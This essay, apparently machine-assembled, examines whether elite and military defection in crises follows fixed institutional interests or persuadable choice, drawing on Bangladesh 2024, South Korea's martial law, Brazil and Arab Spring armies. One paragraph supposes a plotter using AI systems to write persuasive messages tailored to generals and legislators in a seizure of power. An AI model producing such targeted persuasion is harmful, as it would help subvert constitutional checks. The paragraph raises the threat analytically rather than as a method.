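# Elite Defection: Fixed Interests or Persuadable Choice?

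## What elite defection is and what the two explanations claim

Elite defection occurs when people whose offices a ruler depends on stop cooperating, as when a general refuses to pass on an order to shoot, a minister resigns, or a legislator votes against the ruler. It often decides whether a revolution or coup succeeds. Scholars disagree about how much these people's interests and institutions determine their choice beforehand, and how much it depends on what they come to believe during the crisis.

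On the morning of 5 August 2024, crowds marched on Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, to drive out the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. An officer commanding troops on a road into the city might have faced a choice about whether to obey orders to stop them, by force if necessary, without knowing whether the soldiers would shoot or whether the units on the other roads would. If the officer refused while everyone else obeyed, the march would fail anyway and the officer would probably be court-martialled. But an officer who obeyed when everyone else refused would have to answer to the next government for dead civilians.

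That officer is invented, but the setting is real. According to OHCHR's *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), the report of a UN human rights office inquiry, the army and the border guards helped plan how to stop the march. On the day, the police shot and killed many protesters while the army and border guards "largely stood by". Some witnesses told the UN investigators that junior officers had told the army chief, at a large meeting on 3 August, that they did not want to shoot. According to two serving officers cited in *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024), the chief and his generals decided on the night before Hasina fled that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew.

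Two weeks earlier, the same army had behaved differently. OHCHR found that after the government deployed it on 20 July, soldiers in some places fired on protesters who posed no imminent threat, and elsewhere gave cover to police who were killing protesters. The timing of the change is consistent with both explanations. The army's interests may have stayed the same, but by August supporting Hasina no longer served them. Or officers may have changed their minds, or learned at that meeting how many others shared their reluctance.

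### Elites and what they can do

An elite is a person whose office lets them help or block a ruler or a seizure of power, such as a general, minister, legislator or senior official. The word does not refer here to the rich or well-born as a class. Private soldiers are not elites, though a general has to guess what they will do. Defection means withdrawing cooperation from the ruler or faction one has served, by refusing orders, standing aside, changing sides or staging a coup. Acquiescence means going along with a seizure of power, by action or inaction, when one could have resisted, so a legislator whom the plotters have locked up has not acquiesced.

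Defection therefore covers very different acts. *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (Albrecht and Ohl 2016), a study of how soldiers in Bahrain, Yemen and Syria responded to the 2011 uprisings, distinguishes three responses. Soldiers exit by staying in their barracks or going into exile, resist by fighting for the challenger or staging a coup, and stay loyal by using force to defend the regime. Albrecht's summary of the research in The Washington Post, *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*, also counts it as exit when troops deploy but hold their fire, which is roughly what happened in Dhaka. A project at GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, instead distinguishes repressing the protests, siding with the protesters and staging a coup, so it has no separate category for soldiers who do nothing.

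Albrecht and Ohl interviewed more than 100 soldiers and witnesses and concluded that rank matters more than observers usually allow. Commanders mostly obey at the start of an uprising because they prefer a limited but certain place in the regime to a gamble on the next one. Their subordinates have less to lose from a change of regime, and they are the ones who shoot and get shot at. But they also have less freedom, and tend to follow whichever superior can watch, punish or pay them. In Yemen, General Ali Mohsen did not defect in the earliest days, but joined the opposition as the protests continued and the president's son looked likely to inherit power. His division, whose salaries he supplied, went with him. In Syria the top commanders stayed loyal while many lower-ranking soldiers left, and in Bahrain nearly everyone obeyed.

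Much defection is also hard to see. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which voted within hours to lift it. The Korea Times (2024) reported a legislator's account of soldiers at the National Election Commission who removed no servers because they effectively stalled, and of a counterintelligence officer who judged the deployment unlawful and turned back at a highway rest stop. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the army's helicopters cross Seoul's airspace because he could get no clear answer about the flight's purpose. The helicopters reached the assembly more than an hour after the declaration.

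I-CONnect also praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who told his troops to wait short of Seogang Bridge instead of crossing to parliament. Prosecutors have since indicted Cho for his part in deploying troops to the assembly, and The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports their position that his conduct does not amount to refusing orders. Their evidence, according to Herald Business, includes an instruction to the units at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons. Anyone counting defections has to decide whether to include Cho, and because an indictment is not a verdict, the answer may change as the courts learn more.

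### Three situations that are easy to confuse

In Dhaka, the elites were deciding whether to keep supporting an incumbent who faced mass protest. In Seoul, Yoon was already president but needed soldiers to help him seize power that the constitution did not give him, and some officers refused.

Jair Bolsonaro, who lost Brazil's 2022 presidential election, needed the same kind of help. *Ex-comandantes do Exército e da FAB confirmam à PF que Bolsonaro fez* (A Gazeta do Acre, 2024) reports that the former commanders of the army and air force testified that they had repeatedly rejected a coup proposal. The navy commander, Almir Garnier, had reportedly offered Bolsonaro his troops. Newsday reported during the 2025 trial that the plan went no further because the army commander would not support it. The court convicted both Bolsonaro and Garnier, according to Common Dreams.

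Elites can also hand over their own power. In March 1933 the Centre Party in the German parliament voted for the enabling act, which gave Hitler the right to amend the constitution. In 1940 the French parliament, meeting at Vichy, voted full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain. Ermakoff (2008), in *Ruling Oneself Out*, calls such votes "collective abdications", because the members surrender power and make the surrender legitimate.

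Inaction means something different in each setting. A battalion that stays in barracks while a crowd storms the palace has defected. If it stays in barracks while a plotter's men occupy parliament, and it could have stopped them, it has acquiesced. But if the plotter was counting on the battalion to occupy parliament, staying in barracks wrecks the plot. And a parliament whose consent the seizer wants has to act by voting. We should therefore be careful about applying evidence from one setting to another. For example, the fact that soldiers dislike shooting at civilians may have very little bearing on a seizure of power in which nobody has to shoot.

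### The two explanations, strong and weak

A structural explanation attributes defection to conditions that exist before the crisis, such as institutional interests, recruitment and material stakes. In the strongest version of this explanation, the crisis only reveals what those conditions had already determined, so someone with the promotion lists, payroll and family trees could have predicted which officers would shoot.

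Bou Nassif's *Endgames*, a book on the Arab uprisings of 2011, comes fairly close to this. He argues that coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to make a coup difficult, shapes how officers respond to mass protests. Where the ruler has filled the officer corps with members of his own sect or ethnic group, those officers will probably stay loyal whatever their rank. Bou Nassif grants that such arrangements are not "set in stone", though they tend to last for decades. The GIGA project claims that military leaders choose whichever option benefits them most. This explains their choice by their interests, but those interests need not be fixed beforehand, because what benefits a general may depend on who will win, which nobody knows in the middle of an uprising. The weakest structural claim, which hardly anyone would deny, is that prior conditions rule some options out and change the odds of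 the rest.

A contingent choice is one that prior conditions leave open, so that events, beliefs or individuals in the crisis decide it. The usual starting point for this tradition is Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter's 1986 work on transitions from authoritarian rule. In the strongest version, even complete knowledge of the regime on the eve of the crisis would not let anyone predict which side the key people would take, and a ruler who fell might survive if the same week happened again. In the weakest version, most officeholders have effectively made their choice already, but a meeting or a rumour can still sway the few who have not.

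The weak versions of the two explanations are compatible. One can believe that an officer corps drawn from the ruler's own sect makes mass refusal very unlikely, and also that one particular brigadier could have chosen either to obey or to refuse. The dispute is over how many elites could choose either way, and whether they hold the posts where a single refusal changes the outcome.

Brazil shows why this is difficult to settle. Three service commanders heard proposals from the same president and did not all give the same answer. That seems to count against the strong structural view. But the services recruit and promote separately and have separate institutional memories, so a determined structuralist can usually find some earlier difference that explains Garnier's choice.

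### Fixed, predictable, contingent, persuadable

Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, found eight distinct uses of the word "contingent", including chance, free will, unpredictability and the meeting of separate causal chains. For elite defection, it helps to distinguish four properties. A choice is fixed in advance if conditions before the crisis determine it, and contingent otherwise. It is predictable if an observer could forecast it from the information people have at the time. It is persuadable if another person's messages could change it in the way that person intends.

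A choice can be fixed without being predictable, though people often treat the two as the same. Ballinger retells an example about a hunter with excellent aim who misses a deer because a breeze has just blown a branch into the bullet's path. Every step had a cause that someone could in principle have traced, but the hunter had no way to foresee the miss. Similarly, a colonel's choice may be fixed but hard for others to predict because he resolved twenty years ago never to fire on civilians and told nobody.

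Conversely, an overall pattern can be predictable even when individual cases are not. *Social contingency?* (2014), an essay on social explanation, points out that contingent events need not be random or without pattern. Its example is the towns of Sichuan, which form a regular pattern of nested hexagons even though local accidents affected each town's location. By the same logic, an observer might safely forecast heavy desertion from a losing army without being able to say which conscripts will desert.

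The most important distinction here is between what is contingent and what is persuadable. The historian J. B. Bury, whom Ballinger quotes, imagined a meteorite killing Napoleon early in his career, and compared it with an assassin who hated his policies. Either death would have changed European history, but persuasion might have made a difference only with the assassin, who could have been talked into the killing or out of it.

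A kidney stone may have influenced General Xu Qinxian's refusal to take part in enforcing martial law in Beijing in 1989. On 18 May his superiors ordered Xu, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, to send 15,000 troops into the city against the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. In the court-martial transcript published as Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu says that his unit should carry out the order but that he personally "was unwilling to participate". He had come to the meeting from hospital, weak and in pain after passing a kidney stone the evening before. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian 2026) raises the possibility that this clouded his judgement. Xu also gave serious reasons, chiefly that soldiers could not tell good people from bad in such a crowd and that blood would flow. The kidney stone may therefore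 have made no difference, but if it did affect his decision, nobody could have planned it.

Xu could also be persuaded. The army's political commissar failed to change his mind that night, but Torigian recounts that fellow officers succeeded the next day by urging him to think of the big picture, and he began giving instructions for the operation. This came too late to affect the outcome, because Yang Shangkun, the secretary-general of the Central Military Commission, had already decided the previous night to strip him of his command. The 38th Group Army went to Beijing without him.

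Whether a choice is persuadable can also depend on who is doing the persuading. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of South Korea's special forces, told a parliamentary committee that Yoon had telephoned him directly and ordered him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*, Kwak then asked his field commanders whether to go in with warning shots or cut off the electricity. They told him no, and he decided they were right. In this account, the president failed to persuade Kwak, but Kwak's own subordinates did, or at least they settled his doubts. Four days earlier he had given a simpler account, reported in Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). He said that the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he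 had judged the order clearly illegal and defied it. In that version, perhaps nobody persuaded him. Kwak gave both accounts after martial law had collapsed, when he had every reason to show himself in a good light.

The same distinctions matter for AI-enabled seizures of power, in which a plotter might use AI systems to write messages tailored to each general or legislator. If prior stakes or chance determine what these people do, the messages will achieve little, and the plotter will have to change the stakes or replace the people. If they can be persuaded, the messages might win over the few elites the attempt depends on, though the other side could write to them too.

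## The argument that institutional interests decide

Prior stakes settle what generals and ministers do in a crisis only if three conditions hold. Their institutions must have given them something to lose or gain if the ruler falls, they must know roughly what it is, and they must act on it when the crowds arrive, even if they are frightened or ashamed. If nearly all of them meet these conditions, their stakes have largely settled the pattern of loyalty and defection before the crisis begins.

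The modern form of this argument grew out of the question of why so few populations overthrow governments they loathe. Theda Skocpol, in a classic work on revolution, attributed this to the strength of the state, above all its control of the means of coercion. Bellin (2004), in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, used the same idea to explain why so few governments in the Middle East and North Africa had even begun a transition to democracy. In her view, the region differed from others because its armies and police were exceptionally willing and able to crush a challenge. She did not think poverty or weak civil society could be the reason, because African countries with the same handicaps had begun transitions in the early 1990s.

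Bellin treats will and capacity as separate. South Korea's rulers could have crushed the protests of 1987 but chose not to, while Benin's rulers in 1989 wanted to crush theirs but lacked the capacity. She argues that a security force is more likely to give way when the government can no longer pay it, when the regime loses a foreign patron (as eastern European regimes did when Moscow stopped backing them), when the force is run by rules rather than personal favour, or when the protests are so large and socially mixed that repression would be too damaging. She does not regard any of these conditions as necessary or sufficient.

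Most of the region's regimes looked safe on all four factors in 2004. They spent an average of 6.7% of national income on defence, compared with 3.8% worldwide. Western governments wanted oil and feared Islamists, so they kept supporting many of these regimes after the Cold War. Most of the armies were run on personal favour, and Bellin saw no mass movement for reform like South Korea's anywhere in the region.

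### Where the stakes come from

The condition that reveals most about elites' interests is whether the force is run by rules or by favour. Bellin calls a force institutionalised if it promotes on merit, offers a predictable career and stops officers from preying on the public. In a patrimonial force, the good posts go to relatives, friends and members of favoured groups, and officers use them to get rich. This difference affects whether officers expect to be "ruined by reform". Officers in an institutionalised army have a profession and an identity apart from the government, so they can imagine serving the next one. This corporate autonomy may also give them a reason to give up power. In Brazil and Argentina, according to Bellin, the military handed government back to civilians partly because it feared for the unity of the armed forces.

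Rulers often don't want officers to have that kind of independence. Bou Nassif cites research finding that more autocrats have lost power to coups than to civil wars, popular protests and foreign invasions combined, and that only about a fifth of deposed autocrats escape punishment. So rulers coup-proof their militaries, and each method gives officers different stakes.

Stacking makes an officer's career depend on his sect or his personal ties to the ruler. Hafez al-Asad, then Syria's ruler, gave command of the air force to a trusted friend who was not a pilot and could hardly expect another president to keep him. Bellin thought many officers from the Alawi minority, the Asads' own sect, would also lose their privileges under a new regime, and perhaps their lives. Bou Nassif explains that stacking reinforces itself, because a ruler who favours one group alienates the rest, which makes him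 more dependent on the favoured group and less able to open its posts to anyone else.

Money can give officers a stake in the regime even if they have no family or sectarian tie to the ruler. Bellin notes that Egypt raised its military budget by 22% in the same year it cut subsidies on basic goods by 14%. But privileges bind only the people who receive them. Where a ruler enriches the generals and neglects their subordinates, Bou Nassif expects a split between the generations. Stacking is less likely to produce this split because it also favours junior members of the ruler's group.

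A ruler can also make a coup more dangerous for plotters by building up a rival force, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, that would fight the army if it attempted one. But this gives the army a grievance, and if crowds later overwhelm the police, army officers may see little reason to rescue the ruler who underfunded them. *Civil Military Linkages and Authoritarian Regime Survival During the Arab Spring* describes this pattern in Tunisia, where President Ben Ali favoured his Presidential Guard while the army stayed badly equipped and underpaid. Bou Nassif distinguishes this from playing officers off against one another inside the army, which makes them distrust each other, whereas an outside rival tends to unite them. Dworschak, in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, argues that whether parallel forces lead to defection depends heavily on why the government divided its forces.

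A measure that protects a ruler from his officers may leave him exposed to a crowd. Bou Nassif thinks stacking is an exception, because it can protect a ruler from both.

### What soldiers, party officials and cronies stand to lose

The same reasoning extends to elites outside the army. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes (1999) sorts dictatorships by who controls access to office. In a military regime, a group of officers chooses the leader. In a single-party regime, the party controls careers. In a personalist regime, one individual controls access to office, even if he is a military officer or belongs to a party.

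Most professional soldiers, she argues, care more about the survival and effectiveness of the military than about governing. If quarrels over policy or succession threaten to split the armed forces, most officers would rather return to barracks, where they usually keep their rank and often get a larger budget from a nervous civilian government. Party officials want to hold office and have no similar institution to return to, so they do best if all factions stay united and in office. A dictator's personal associates have even less to fall back on, because they often have no independent following and have taken part in his corruption. They will normally stay with him unless the money runs out.

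Geddes checked this against 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries since 1946. Military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personalist regimes 15 and single-party regimes almost 23. The military average would have been much lower if she had counted regimes that lasted less than three years, most of which were military. In an average five-year period, 35% of military regimes ended, compared with 20% of personalist and 8% of single-party ones. Income per head was typically still growing slightly, by 0.4%, in the year before a military regime fell, but it typically dropped by about 4% in the year before a single-party regime fell.

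This is roughly what one would expect if party officials lose much more than officers do by leaving power. But the figures describe regimes, and a regime can last for reasons that have little to do with what insiders want. Geddes herself mentions that single parties recruit from a wider part of society and give ambitious people a way to advance. Magaloni, in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, also asks why some ruling parties split and others don't if everyone in them gains from unity, and how the dictator stops powerful rivals from emerging inside the party. A structuralist can reply that incentives also vary within each type of regime, for instance with how securely the party shares out its offices. That may be right, but then we can no longer predict what a given minister will do from the label "single-party regime".

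### Reading interests off behaviour

Once we know what someone did, we can easily find an interest that fits. If an army shoots, we can say that it was protecting its privileges, but if it had refused, we could have said that it was protecting its reputation or its unity. An explanation that fits either outcome equally well doesn't show that interests decided it.

In some cases, structuralists can identify officers' interests without inferring them from the outcome. Seven years before the uprisings of 2011, Bellin classified the militaries of Egypt and Tunisia as highly institutionalised and Syria's as patrimonial. She also argued that large protests could lead an institutionalised force to accept reform, but would not deter officers from repression if they expected reform to ruin them. In 2011, the Egyptian and Tunisian armies did not try to end the protests by shooting, while the Syrian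 army did. Geddes took officers' priorities from existing research on their attitudes in many countries, rather than from how each regime collapsed.

Bellin's success was only partial, however. Her classification was informative about which armies might give way under pressure, but much less so about when the pressure would arrive. She wrote the article to explain why the region's regimes were so durable. The Dartmouth's *Bellin wealth stifles Mid East democracy* (2003) reported a talk at which members of the audience objected that particular countries did not fit her model, and she replied that it was meant to explain the region as a whole. She did not predict the protests, though she acknowledged that a sudden crisis can bring people into the streets in ways that literacy or inequality won't account for. When the protests came in 2011, specialists were left working out what they had "missed"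 and "overestimated", as one of them put it in Middle East Forum's *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring*.

Egypt is also a problem for structuralists because they disagree about what its generals wanted. Bellin (2004) argues that officers in an institutionalised force had comparatively little to fear from reform. Bou Nassif argues that the top generals had a strong interest in keeping President Hosni Mubarak, their benefactor. These interests are nearly opposite, but each theory can explain why the army did not massacre the protesters, so we cannot use its restraint to judge which account is correct. We would need separate evidence about the generals' stakes, such as their pay, their business positions after retirement, or what they said in private. Bou Nassif looked for such evidence in interviews with officers and hundreds of their memoirs, although officers writing after a ruler's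 fall have reasons to make their motives look better than they were.

The list of possible causes has also grown. Lutterbeck explains the Arab armies' behaviour by how institutionalised they were and how closely they were linked to society. Shama (2019), in *To Shoot or to Defect?*, adds the regime's legitimacy and international aid. With about half a dozen uprisings to explain, four or five factors can fit nearly any result if the analyst can decide afterwards which mattered most. *Military Revolt and Repression in the Arab Spring*, a conference paper, argues that many early accounts misread Syria and that some relied on only three or four cases. Allen (2018), in a dissertation on African armies, still found "no consensus" about why soldiers back reformers or dictators.

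One way to limit this freedom is to rank the factors in advance. Barany does this in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* (2013), where he argues that generals deciding how to respond draw first on what they know about the military, then the state, then society, and finally the outside world. If society turned out to matter most in a united, well-paid army, that would count against his ranking.

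### Benin and Togo: what would the next government do?

Officers' stake in the regime is the difference between life under this ruler and life under the next government. They may know exactly what the ruler gives them, but the next government does not exist yet, so their calculation also depends on the opposition's promises and threats. This is a difficulty for the view that the calculation was complete before the crisis.

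*A question of trust* (Morency-Laflamme, 2018) compares Benin and Togo, neighbouring former French colonies in West Africa whose rulers at the time came from the army. Pro-democracy movements challenged Mathieu Kérékou in Benin in 1989–90 and Gnassingbé Eyadéma in Togo in 1990–93. Kérékou lost power and Eyadéma kept it.

The armies of Benin and Togo were very different. Benin had been one of the most coup-prone countries in Africa, with nine coup attempts in its first 15 years of independence, according to The African Mirror. Its officers belonged to rival generations. The oldest had been sergeants and privates in the French colonial army, others had received their commissions after independence, and the youngest had come back from French academies with radical left-wing ideas. No ethnic group dominated. Kérékou controlled this army by balancing parts of it against each other, which left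 many soldiers with no particular reason to save him. Morency-Laflamme cites an estimate that 90% of military personnel had stopped supporting him by the time of the transition. In Togo, Eyadéma had stacked the army with loyalists, creating a core of soldiers with a great deal to lose.

Morency-Laflamme doesn't think this structural explanation is sufficient. Balancing the factions only left open the possibility of an alliance between soldiers and the opposition. Whether they formed one also depended on whether the movement was united and nonviolent, whether its leaders had social ties to soldiers, and whether they promised to respect the soldiers' interests. In Togo, officers could read what they would lose under the next government in resolutions from the opposition side, which called for the forced retirement of many senior officers, the arrest of some who were close to Eyadéma, and a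 complete overhaul of army recruitment.

A structuralist can argue that gentler resolutions would not have changed anything, because stacking also limits what an opposition can credibly promise. People whom the ruler has kept out of the army for decades will want to get in, which means removing some of those already there. The officers know this, so they would discount any assurance that their jobs were safe. On this view, the harsh demands were a consequence of the stacking and had little influence of their own.

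The comparison cannot settle the matter, because Togo had both a stacked army and a threatening opposition, and Benin had neither. To separate the two we would want a stacked army facing an opposition that made generous and believable offers. But even the structural reply concedes something. In an army like Benin's, where soldiers were not tightly bound to the ruler, an opposition could still affect what they believed they stood to lose. (They might also disagree about what their interests were in the first place, which is a separate difficulty.)

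Benin also shows that the word "capacity" is ambiguous. Bellin's example of a regime with the will to repress but not the capacity was Kérékou's. If nine-tenths of his soldiers had abandoned him, then much of his incapacity came from their unwillingness to serve him.

### Generals, lieutenants and the army as a whole

When someone says that "the military" acted in its interest, they may mean the interest of the institution, its commanders or its troops, and these can differ. The institution has an interest in staying united. A general may want to keep a lucrative position. A lieutenant has to carry out any order to shoot, and may be recognised by the victims' families afterwards.

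Bou Nassif gives reasons to expect junior and middle-ranking officers to be less reliable than their commanders in an uprising. Generals lose some of their moral authority when they order men to kill unarmed compatriots instead of foreign invaders. Younger officers are further from the ruler's circle, feel more of the hardships that brought people into the streets, and may have professional reasons to welcome a change of leadership.

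He put his claim most strongly in the article *Generals and Autocrats* (2015), which argues that decades of coup-proofing "predetermined" both whether the military elite had a vested interest in the regime and whether it had the capacity to defend it. Commanders in Syria had both, those in Egypt had only the interest, and those in Tunisia had neither. Capacity depends largely on the relationship between senior officers and their subordinates, so the article allows that a general and a captain may want different things.

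Syria fits this argument best. According to *How Coup-Proofing Structured Military Response to Protest in Egypt and Syria* (2020), a chapter of *Endgames*, the Asads' Sunni opponents, whether soldiers or civilians, never found enough Alawi officers willing to join them. Besides rewarding the top brass, the regime used stacking, which gave Alawi officers of every rank something to fear from a Sunni-led victory. The generals could therefore order repression with less worry about what their Alawi subordinates would do. The verb in the chapter's title, "structured", which Bou Nassif also uses in the book's introduction, is more cautious than "decide".

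In Libya, some units defected wholesale while others stayed and fought for Muammar al-Qaddafi. No single interest of "the Libyan army" can explain both. A structural account has to examine each unit's relations with the ruler and with the other units. Bou Nassif recommends this approach, urging scholars to divide armies by faction as well as by rank.

Separating the military's leaders from its rank and file is the right reply to the objection, and in principle it is compatible with the structuralist argument, since rank, sect and pay are all visible before a crisis. Silverman, in a paper on the Arab uprisings, models the two groups as acting in sequence. The leadership first chooses whether to retain, replace or remove the regime, and the rank and file then accept the decision or desert. The leaders' best choice therefore depends on what they think the soldiers will do. Knowing both groups'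 interests may be enough to predict the outcome if the leaders also know the soldiers' interests, but it may not be enough if the leaders have to guess.

### When loyal generals fear a mutiny

Bou Nassif says that the Egyptian generals remained loyal to Mubarak until the end, but that once demonstrators had occupied Tahrir Square in central Cairo, they feared a coup by lower-ranking officers who sympathised with the uprising. Ordering their subordinates to open fire would have served the generals' own interests, taken alone, but they did not do so because they thought the order might set off an open mutiny.

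The structural reply is that coup-proofing itself produced this expectation. Mubarak's favours went to the top, which left the middle and lower ranks with little to defend, and any competent general knew this. If so, the belief adds nothing to the explanation, because anyone who had studied the officers' rewards could have predicted both the subordinates' attitude and the generals' fear of it. Bellin describes something similar in Iran in 1979, where soldiers were already refusing to shoot and deserting in growing numbers when the chief of staff, fearing that the army would otherwise fall apart, declared it neutral.

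This is persuasive up to a point, but the Iranian chief of staff could see the mutinies, whereas the Egyptian generals were acting on fear of one that had not happened. Because they never gave the order, nobody found out whether the captains would have obeyed. If the generals had expected obedience, they might well have ordered repression, even though their stakes would have been the same. According to Bou Nassif, the fear took hold after the crowds occupied the square, so even if coup-proofing had made the officer corps fragile, something that happened during the crisis made the generals act on that fragility. "Predetermined" seems too strong a word for the generals' decision. Bellin's own review of the uprisings, *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012), gives structure, agency, intention and contingency complementary roles.

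Geddes's model shows more exactly where interests leave the outcome open. In it, most officers prefer to stay in barracks and a minority prefer to seize power, but both groups care most about keeping the military united. The table gives her illustrative payoffs, with the majority's first.

| | Minority intervenes | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority intervenes** | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
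| **Majority stays in barracks** | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

This is a coordination game, meaning that each side's best choice depends on what the other chooses. If both stay in barracks or both intervene, neither gains by switching alone. The officers' interests are fixed, but they are compatible with either a coup or no coup. Suppose the minority has already seized the capital and looks committed. The majority now gets 4 by going along and 3 by resisting, so it goes along with a coup it never wanted. But a minority that moves alone gets −20.

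In 1981, a small group of Spanish officers seized parliament, expecting King Juan Carlos and the rest of the military to accept the coup. According to the evidence Geddes reviews, most officers probably would have accepted it if the king had not immediately begun telephoning senior commanders to say he would resist. Some opposed the coup out of loyalty to him. Others took the calls as a sign of which side their colleagues were likely to take, and wanted to be on it. A structuralist can fairly point out that the king had authority over the army before the coup. But his access to a telephone that night was not an institutional interest, and Geddes thinks the coup might have succeeded without it.

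In Geddes's model of a ruling party, by contrast, a rival faction gets 8 from holding office alongside the leader's faction and 3 from being excluded while the party rules. If the leader's faction has lost office, the rival gets 5 by staying in office and 0 by leaving. Geddes calls this a Staghunt, after hunters who can only catch a stag if nobody leaves the circle. With these numbers, however, each faction does better in office whatever the other does, so it hardly needs to predict what the other will do. If the payoffs are realistic, the structural argument is much stronger for party officials than for professional soldiers.

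Alawi officers in Syria may have been closer to the party officials. An officer who was sure that a victorious opposition would ruin him whatever he did had reason to fight without first working out what his colleagues intended. If the opposition could convince him that it would spare early defectors, he would then have to consider how many other officers had heard the same promise and believed it.

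## The argument from uncertainty in the study of democratic transitions

In Geddes's coordination game, officers are unsure what their colleagues will do, but they know what they themselves want. O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) argued in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, however, that when a dictatorship begins to open up, most of the groups whose interests a political scientist would normally identify in advance, such as the army, business and the unions, become divided and hesitant about what their interests are. If so, even someone who knew the regime's payroll and promotion lists perfectly could not work out which side a general would take.

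The book grew out of a project that the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, began in 1979 with scholars of Latin America and southern Europe. Several of them had spent years explaining why military dictatorships had taken over much of South America in the 1960s and 1970s, relying heavily on economic forces such as late and dependent industrialisation. Then some of those dictatorships began to liberalise. In *Speculations about the Prospective Demise of Authoritarian Regimes and Its Possible Consequences*, a paper for the project's first workshop, Schmitter conceded that theories of why such regimes had to emerge, and would presumably last, did not explain their decline well. He and O'Donnell were also arguing against an older view that a country must meet a long list of conditions before it can become democratic.

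O'Donnell argued at a 1980 conference that the new approach reflected a change in the world as well as in scholars' mood. According to Middlebrook's *Notes on Transitions from Authoritarian Rule in Latin America and Latin Europe*, O'Donnell said the earlier coups had seemed to trap people in their roles, whereas a dictatorship that began to crack created "privileged moments" in which they could change what happened next.

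### Why knowing the interests might not be enough

O'Donnell and Schmitter define a transition as the interval between one political regime and the next. It begins when authoritarian rulers announce that they will respect more individual and group rights, and other people believe them. It may end in democracy, another dictatorship or a revolution. During the transition, people are fighting over the rules of politics, so they cannot tell which of their resources will still count in a year.

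A minister deciding whether to allow an election, for example, would like to know how many people support the government, but years of censorship and fear have hidden this from him. In Brazil, the results of the 1974 congressional elections surprised the military government and contradicted the opinion polls. In Spain before Franco's death, according to Middlebrook, the Communists expected far more votes than they later got, and the Socialists greatly underestimated their own support.

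O'Donnell and Schmitter accept that class and economic structure affect a transition. But they think these influence individual decisions more loosely than in normal times, so accident, haste, poor information and the talents of particular people often decide the outcome. They call such change "underdetermined".

Much of what they describe, however, shows only that the participants could not predict the outcome, not that prior conditions left it open. Spanish voters may have settled on their parties long before anyone counted the votes. Still, politicians had to act before they knew how people would vote, and their actions depended on their guesses. To explain what the politicians did, we need to know what they believed, even if the facts they were guessing about were already fixed.

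### Hard-liners and soft-liners

O'Donnell and Schmitter divide a regime's members into hard-liners and soft-liners. Hard-liners believe that authoritarian rule can and should continue, if necessary behind a democratic façade. Some are opportunists who want to keep their jobs and their share of the spoils. If all hard-liners were like this, a transition would mostly require offering them enough to accept it. But the core hard-liners reject democracy "viscerally" and believe they have a mission to protect the country from it. They are likely to keep plotting coups even after democracy has arrived.

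Soft-liners may start out just as willing as hard-liners to use repression, but they come to believe that the regime will eventually need elections of some kind to justify itself and cannot wait too long before restoring some freedoms. They needn't be democrats. Some want a limited opening that keeps them in office, some hope to win elections, and others have gotten what they wanted from the dictatorship and are content to retire.

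The book's best-known claim is that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime, mainly between hard-liners and soft-liners. In Brazil and Spain, senior figures decided to liberalise while the opposition was weak and disorganised. In Portugal, middle-ranking officers began the opening in 1974, and popular mobilisation quickly pushed them from liberalisation to democracy. In Greece, Peru and Argentina around 1970, a strong civilian opposition heavily influenced the decision to liberalise, but soft-liners could carry it out only after several putsches and purges.

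Soft-liners would have the most control over an opening if they began it while the regime was succeeding, but that is when their colleagues see the least reason to risk one. They therefore often have to wait for a crisis, when they have less control.

Once the opening begins, they can threaten the opposition with a coup if it asks for too much. This threat weakens over time, because a hard-line coup would now have to overthrow the soft-liners as well. The people who began by threatening a coup therefore become the main guarantors against one. O'Donnell and Schmitter attach particular importance to "swingmen", well-placed and respected officers who may support the transition because they think it is good for the army. Many other officers simply want to end up on the winning side, and when in doubt they back whoever is already in charge. (Adam Przeworski, another member of the project, modelled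 this kind of calculation with a threshold for each person.)

By this stage, the soft-liners' earlier decisions have given them a strong interest in preventing a coup, so nobody has to persuade them to oppose one. They may not have foreseen this when they started.

### Pacts and promises

A pact is an agreement among a small group of leaders about how to exercise power, in which each guarantees the others' vital interests. O'Donnell and Schmitter describe a bargain that might get the army out of government. The military leader restores basic rights and allows some public debate over policy. In exchange, moderate opponents agree to avoid violence, to wait before pressing their claim to govern, and not to seek punishment for the regime's abuses.

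After the Colombian military overthrew Gustavo Rojas Pinilla in May 1957, civilian leaders of the Liberal and Conservative parties met in Spain and agreed to share power and elected posts. Their pact governed party politics for about twenty years. Middlebrook's report attributes the agreement largely to the devastation of the previous decade's political violence. In a 1956 declaration, the two parties had already accepted joint blame for the fall of the democratic regime in 1948.

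O'Donnell and Schmitter point out that pacts move a country towards democracy by undemocratic means, since a few leaders settle matters among themselves and keep some issues away from voters. They also do not think every transition needs a pact, because discredited rulers may have nothing left to bargain with and strong ones may be able to dictate the terms.

Pacts show how an opponent's words can change a general's decision without changing his values. A general who expects to go to prison under the next government has good reason to resist it, but he may step aside if he believes a promise that he will be safe. The Togolese opposition instead called for senior officers to lose their posts or face arrest.

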